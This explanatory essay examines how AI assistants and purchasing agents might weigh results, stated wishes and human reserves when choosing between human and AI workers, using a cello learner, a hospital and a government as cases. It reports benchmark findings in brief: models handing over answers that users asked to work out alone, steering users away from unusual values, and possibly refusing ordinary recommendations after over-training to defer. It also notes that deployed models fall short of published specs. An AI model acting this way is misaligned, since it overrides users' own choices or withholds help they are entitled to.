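An AI system that is honest about its abilities still has to decide whom to book, what to buy or what to recommend. It could simply pick whoever or whatever does the job best for the money. It could follow each person's stated wishes about who does what. Or it could leave certain tasks to people unless told otherwise. Each policy fails in some cases, and how it fails depends on whom the system is working for.

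| The system's job | Results alone | Stated wishes | Human reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing Ana's teacher | Books the AI tutor although she would rather have a person | Has nothing to go on if she has never said | Books a costly teacher for a pupil who only wants to pass an exam |
| Buying for a hospital | Replaces the nurse who sits with frightened patients | Gets conflicting orders from patients and staff | Keeps people reading scans that machines read better |
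| Advising a government | Closes services that would be hard to restart | Misses losses that people regret only together | Makes a choice that belongs to citizens |

### Ana, the hospital and the government

Following stated wishes suits Ana's assistant best, because the lessons are hers. But she had no reason to say she wanted a human teacher when no machine could teach the cello well. If she now asks for "cello lessons", an assistant that waits for explicit instructions will treat the choice between a person and a machine as open. It could also take her too literally. If she once swore never to let a machine teach her, she may only have been annoyed with a bad early machine tutor.

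If some teaching were reserved for humans, Ana, who wants a human teacher, would get one only by luck, and a pupil preparing for an exam in June would pay more than necessary. A milder default is for the assistant to include at least one human teacher whenever it lists options. This adds a line to the list and leaves the decision to the pupil.

The hospital's purchasing agent has to choose people or AI to read 20,000 emergency scans a year and to sit with patients before surgery. Suppose 1,000 of the scans show something serious, and human readers miss 5% of these while the AI misses 3%. If the agent reserves the scans for people, they will miss 20 more serious findings a year than the AI would.

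An AI agent that chooses between bids for a hospital by their results will choose well for reading scans, but probably not for sitting with patients. If the hospital scores bids on waiting times, complaints and cost, a tablet that answers questions instantly will beat a nurse. The agent will leave out the comfort of human company because nobody gave it a way to count it, not because it judged that comfort to be small.

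The agent also can't simply do what everyone wants. Some patients want a nurse, others would rather be left alone with the tablet, and the radiologists may want to keep reading scans themselves. The hospital also has to hire nurses before it knows which patients will ask for them, so a survey would help. If the hospital operates on 50 people a day, a fifth of them want company, and one nurse can sit with ten, it needs one nurse for this, rather than none or the five it would take to sit with everyone.

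A government that automated whatever machines did well might take away the parts of their jobs that people like best. *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 202 American workers about 171 tasks they knew well. Workers associated the tasks most exposed to AI with creativity, happiness and freedom, and the less exposed ones with personal contact and relationships. A task is "exposed" if AI could plausibly do it or speed it up a lot, so some of these workers may keep their tasks and do them faster. Ranjit and colleagues extended the ratings to 10,131 tasks by having language models imitate the workers, which makes the wider pattern less certain.

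Stated wishes are a poor guide for a government too, because surveys mix what people want for themselves with what they want for others. People's separate choices can also end a service that most of them value. A reserve is most useful here. Suppose closing the staffed benefits offices would save $2 million a year, but reopening them later would cost $30 million in recruitment and training. Keeping them open for a three-year trial would cost $6 million. If people turn out to want the offices, the trial will have saved the government the $30 million. The trial is worth paying for if the chance that people will want them is above 6/30, or 20%, even before counting what the offices are worth to visitors in the meantime.

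The calculation assumes that three years is long enough to find out. An AI adviser can do this calculation and point out the assumption, but ministers who answer to voters should decide. They should also set an end date, or the offices may stay open only because nobody has reconsidered the question.

No single policy fits all three jobs. An assistant should follow a person's wishes about her own life. Where mistakes affect other people, the work should meet a minimum standard, judged by its results. Someone entitled to spend the money must decide whether to have a reserve.

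### How an assistant could find out

The assistant should first ask Ana whether she wants a human teacher for its own sake or because she expects a person to teach better. It could adapt the list of reasons that Wheeler and colleagues offered their respondents and add the answer "I'd want a person even if a machine taught just as well."

To ask useful questions, the system needs some idea of what it is looking for. Edelman and colleagues point out that to learn whether someone values integrity, you have to know to ask about situations such as those where telling the truth would be unkind. An assistant that asks only about price, level and time slots won't learn that Ana cares who teaches her.

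The second step is to look at her past choices, particularly those where she gave something up to have a person do the job. Queuing for a cashier while the self-service tills stood empty is some evidence that she values human involvement. A choice where the person was also cheaper, or was the only option, is no evidence of this. The assistant shouldn't generalise too far, because someone can want a human teacher and a robot cleaner.

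It should also discount choices that it prompted. Edelman and colleagues warn that after long conversations it becomes hard to tell what users would have asked for on their own from suggestions they merely accepted. If the assistant has put the AI tutor at the top of the list ten times and Ana has tapped it each time, the assistant has learned little about her except that she trusts the list.

Memory makes such inferences easier but can also make mistakes last. OpenAI's current Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, has a subsection on context. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that this subsection explains how conversations and memories should inform a model's understanding of what people want. If Ana asked for the cheapest of everything in a month when she was short of money, an assistant could still be choosing the cheapest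 options for her years later. The assistant should tell her what it has inferred so that she can correct it.

The third step is to tell her how much more money and time the human option would take. The assistant might say that the teacher charges $15 more a lesson than the AI tutor and that she will probably take twice as long to learn the suite. It should first ask what she wants, because if it starts with these figures, she may say what she can afford instead. Her reaction also helps show how strong her wish is. If she accepts the teacher at $20 but not at $40, the assistant knows roughly when to raise the matter again.

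The last step is to revisit the answer when something relevant changes, such as the teacher's fee or Ana's reason for playing. Asking every week would pressure her. If there is a 2% chance each time that she gives in because she is tired of defending her choice, the chance that she gives in within a year is 1 − 0.98⁵², or about 65%. She could avoid this by choosing the next review date herself.

### Why prices and clicks are not enough

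A company can't tell from purchases and clicks alone how much people value a human's participation. Ana's $20 pays for advice, encouragement and half an hour in a warm room as well as a human teacher, so her purchase doesn't show how much she values the teacher being human. And if the platform has stopped offering human teachers, its records will show no demand for them, even if customers still want them.

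Things people do for themselves often leave no record. When Ana plays after supper, she buys nothing and clicks on nothing, so a system that learned only from transactions might treat the hour as empty time to fill.

Clicks also record what holds people's attention rather than what they value. Edelman and colleagues describe how a wish for meaningful connection becomes an engagement figure for the recommendation system, then a daily user count for the company, and finally revenue for its investors. A man who talks to a chatbot for three hours because none of his friends is free will look in the data like someone who prefers chatbots to friends.

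### How well models support people's agency

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 language models for six kinds of behaviour that support human agency, which it defines as the capacity to shape one's future through action. One model wrote 500 messages from imaginary users for each behaviour, and another graded the replies by deducting points for specific faults.

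| Behaviour | What the imaginary user does | Average score | Some of the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Leaves out crucial information | 24.2% | Twelve older models under 10%, four of the newest between 62% and 81% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Puts an unusual value ahead of an ordinary benefit such as money | 42.1% | Meta's models 56.2%, Anthropic's 25.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Includes one false claim in a long paragraph | 39.6% | xAI's models 50.6% |
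| Defer important decisions | Asks the model to make a major life decision | 39.2% | Anthropic's models 59.5%, xAI's 17.8% |
| Encourage learning | Asks for guidance without the answer | 33.5% | Claude Opus 4.1 62.0%, GPT-5 42.9% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Proposes a personal or professional relationship | 33.0% | Claude 3.5 Haiku 93.5%, Claude Sonnet 4 12.7% |

The learning test comes closest to the case of someone who wants to do something themselves. The users explicitly asked the model not to give them the answer, but the typical reply explained the method step by step and then gave the answer. If a model did the same with Ana, it would play her the passage she had just asked to work out alone.

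The test of value manipulation comes closest to Ana's case, where she wants a human teacher. In one example, a user cares a great deal about palindromes and has to choose between them and money. Models scored well if they went along with the odd value instead of steering the user towards the money. Anthropic's models did worst on this test, although they supported agency best overall. Wanting a human teacher is much less strange than a passion for palindromes, so models might respect it more often. But a good assistant should tell Ana the price once, and a fair test would have to distinguish that from steering her.

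Sturgeon and colleagues checked the grading by having 468 people assess 900 of the replies. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the grading model's agreement with the average human score was 0.58, while individual people's agreement with the average of the others was 0.32. The grader did fairly well, but the low agreement among people suggests that they don't share a clear idea of what supporting someone's agency involves.

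The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores don't describe the assistants people use now. They do show how quickly such behaviour can change. Claude 3.5 models scored around 90% for maintaining social boundaries, and Claude 4 models between 12% and 24%. Each test used a single message, so it can't show whether an assistant wears someone down over a year. Sturgeon and colleagues discourage developers from treating the scores as targets. A model trained to defer every important decision might refuse to recommend a teacher even when that was all Ana wanted.

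None of the six tests involves a user who wants another person to do the work. Researchers could add one by giving an assistant the same request with and without that preference, at several prices. A good assistant would book the person if they cost slightly more and check with the user if they cost far more.

### Who gets the enjoyable work

The purchasing agent and the government adviser also affect the people who do the work. In *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work*, Collins, Mieczkowski and colleagues (2026) asked 800 Americans to play a manager who gives each task to either an AI or a human worker. The participants saw how accurate the worker would be compared with the AI and, on a scale from −100 to 100, how much she would enjoy the task compared with her usual work.

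Collins and colleagues fitted the choices to a formula:

Pr(human) = σ(*a* + *b* × accuracy difference + *c* × enjoyment)

Here σ turns any number into a probability, and the ratio *b*/*c* is how many points of enjoyment make up for one point of accuracy. In the first experiment, which didn't mention what was at stake, the ratio was 3.46. In the second, it rose from 2.96 for low-stakes tasks to 4.03 for medium stakes and 6.11 for high stakes.

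Suppose a hospital worker would write a leaflet 5 points less accurately than the AI but enjoy it 25 points more than her usual work. If the leaflet advertises the summer fair, she needs only about 15 points of enjoyment to make up for the lost accuracy, so people would tend to give it to her. If it explains drug doses and people treat it as high stakes, she needs about 31 points, so they would tend to give it to the AI. These figures leave out *a*, any general preference for one kind of worker. People also gave more weight to sparing a worker something unpleasant than to giving her something pleasant.

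Collins and colleagues put the same choices to 21 language models. All of them gave accuracy more weight as the stakes rose, but most shifted much more than people did. At low stakes, 17 of the models gave enjoyment more weight than people did. At high stakes, 19 gave it less, and five always chose the more accurate worker when accuracy and enjoyment conflicted. An employer who lets a model assign work therefore adopts a trade-off between accuracy and enjoyment that perhaps nobody in the company chose. It would be better for the employer to set that trade-off openly, after asking the staff.

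The points on the enjoyment scale are arbitrary, so comparing people with models is more informative than any single rate. The study also measures concern only for the participant, since nobody on the receiving end of these tasks minded who did them. To cover Ana's case, the managers would need a third number, such as how much extra the customer would pay to have a person do the task.

### Splitting the task

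Some of these conflicts disappear if people and machines do different parts of the job. Wheeler and colleagues propose describing delegation with several separate settings: who carries out the task, how closely people and the AI work together, who leads and who has the final say. In their survey, how much of a task people wanted the AI to do had no clear relation to how much collaboration they thought the task needed, after controlling for other factors. A single slider from "human" to "AI" would therefore misrepresent what many of them wanted.

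One respondent wanted an AI to find suitable appointment times but to "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". How much an AI should do also depends on the task. In about 77% of usable answers about scheduling appointments, respondents asked for the AI to carry out the task itself, while in about 92% of those about support in emotional distress, they asked for it to help or work alongside the person.

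These settings divide a task between the user and the AI, but Ana and the hospital's patients also need a way to bring in other people. A patient might want the AI to read her scan, a doctor to decide on the treatment and a nurse to explain it. The hospital could then pay for the doctor and the nurse and still use the AI's more accurate reading.

### What the developers' rules ask for

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on 29 October 2026, presents a Model Spec rewritten around five values. One is human agency, which Newsroom America explains as "strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves". This value fits Ana's playing better than her wish for a teacher, because someone who hires a teacher is asking another person to act. Her wish fits better under a second value, faithfulness to human intent, which OpenAI describes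 as "understanding and helping people pursue what matters to them".

The Spec also ranks the people who give a model instructions. Developers direct their applications within OpenAI's limits, and users direct the work within the developers' limits. A company that sells AI tutoring could presumably build an assistant that books only its own lessons. Ana's wish would then have no effect unless the assistant told her it couldn't book human teachers and she would have to look elsewhere.

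In March 2026 OpenAI said that benefiting humanity is "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously", because OpenAI values people's autonomy. The same reasoning counts against a model that reserved some work for humans on its own initiative, but not against one that helps a town run a reserve its residents have voted for.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude addresses dependence more directly. It treats relying on Claude as acceptable if the person would endorse doing so on reflection, and notes that someone who asks for help with code may or may not want to learn to write it. By that standard, Claude can copy out a duet part for Ana if she has no interest in copying music, but should leave her the fingering she wants to work out herself. But Claude usually has to guess what she would endorse, so it still needs to ask.

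Both companies admit that their models fall short of their published guidelines. Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour "might not always reflect the constitution's ideals", and adds that some of its specialised models don't fully fit the document. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), from the German technology site KIberblick, quotes OpenAI's statement that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the blogger Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they teach little about difficult cases. A patient who asks for a surgeon with a worse record than the machine would be a difficult case.

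### When someone else bears the cost

Suppose that 10 in 1,000 patients die after an operation by a human surgeon and 4 in 1,000 after the same operation by a machine. A patient who understands this may still choose the surgeon, just as competent adults may refuse treatment that would save their lives. But if a hospital assigns a human surgeon by default to all of its 500 patients a year, about three more will die each year, and some of them may not have cared who operated. For dangerous tasks, the default should be the safer option, and informed patients who ask for a human should get one.

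The exchange rates that Collins and colleagues measured would be a bad guide here. Even at high stakes, people on average gave up one point of accuracy for about six points of enjoyment. But they were dividing up unnamed "special projects", so an agent shouldn't apply the same rate when a point of accuracy saves a life.

A patient's informed choice of a human surgeon may also delay other patients' operations. If the surgeon takes three hours and the machine takes two, every two patients who choose the surgeon take up time in which the machine could have done a third operation. The hospital could charge them for the extra hour, but then only richer patients could choose a human. It could also limit the number of human operations while there is a waiting list. The purchasing agent should show the managers this delay, because a patient who chooses the surgeon can't consent to it on behalf of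 those still waiting.

Someone who calls an ambulance for an injured stranger may want to speak to a person. If a human dispatcher takes 30 seconds longer to send the ambulance, the stranger waits longer because of the caller's preference. The service can avoid this delay by having the AI send the ambulance immediately while a person stays on the line with the caller.

Recipients and participants can disagree as well. A nurse may enjoy taking blood and be proud of her skill, while her patient prefers a robot that finds the vein on the first try. The patient should decide, because it is her arm. The nurse's wish still matters when the hospital divides up the rest of her work, and it can decide whether she or the robot takes blood from patients who don't mind.

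Suppose a patient wants a person to wash him at three in the morning, and no nurse wants to do it. His wish is a reason for the hospital to offer higher pay for the shift, but it doesn't give him a claim on any particular nurse. An AI agent that considered only patients' wishes might fill the rota with people who had no real chance to refuse.

Whatever the system decides, it should not pass machine work off as human. Mowshowitz's *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* quotes a rule that Claude should "never deny being an AI to a user who sincerely wants to know". This rule protects Ana while she is talking to Claude, but it doesn't obviously cover an assistant that books her a video lesson from a company whose "teachers" are machines, or a hospital letter that puts a doctor's name on a diagnosis he never read. In both cases she doesn't get the human involvement she asked for, even though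 nobody has lied about who is in the conversation.

The assistant should therefore check who will do the work before booking, and tell Ana if it can't find out. The purchasing agent can write contracts that require suppliers to state which parts a person does. People should also be told when a person is doing what they think a machine does. Someone may tell a machine about a debt or an illness because she believes no person is listening, and a company that secretly has its staff answer her has deceived her just as badly.
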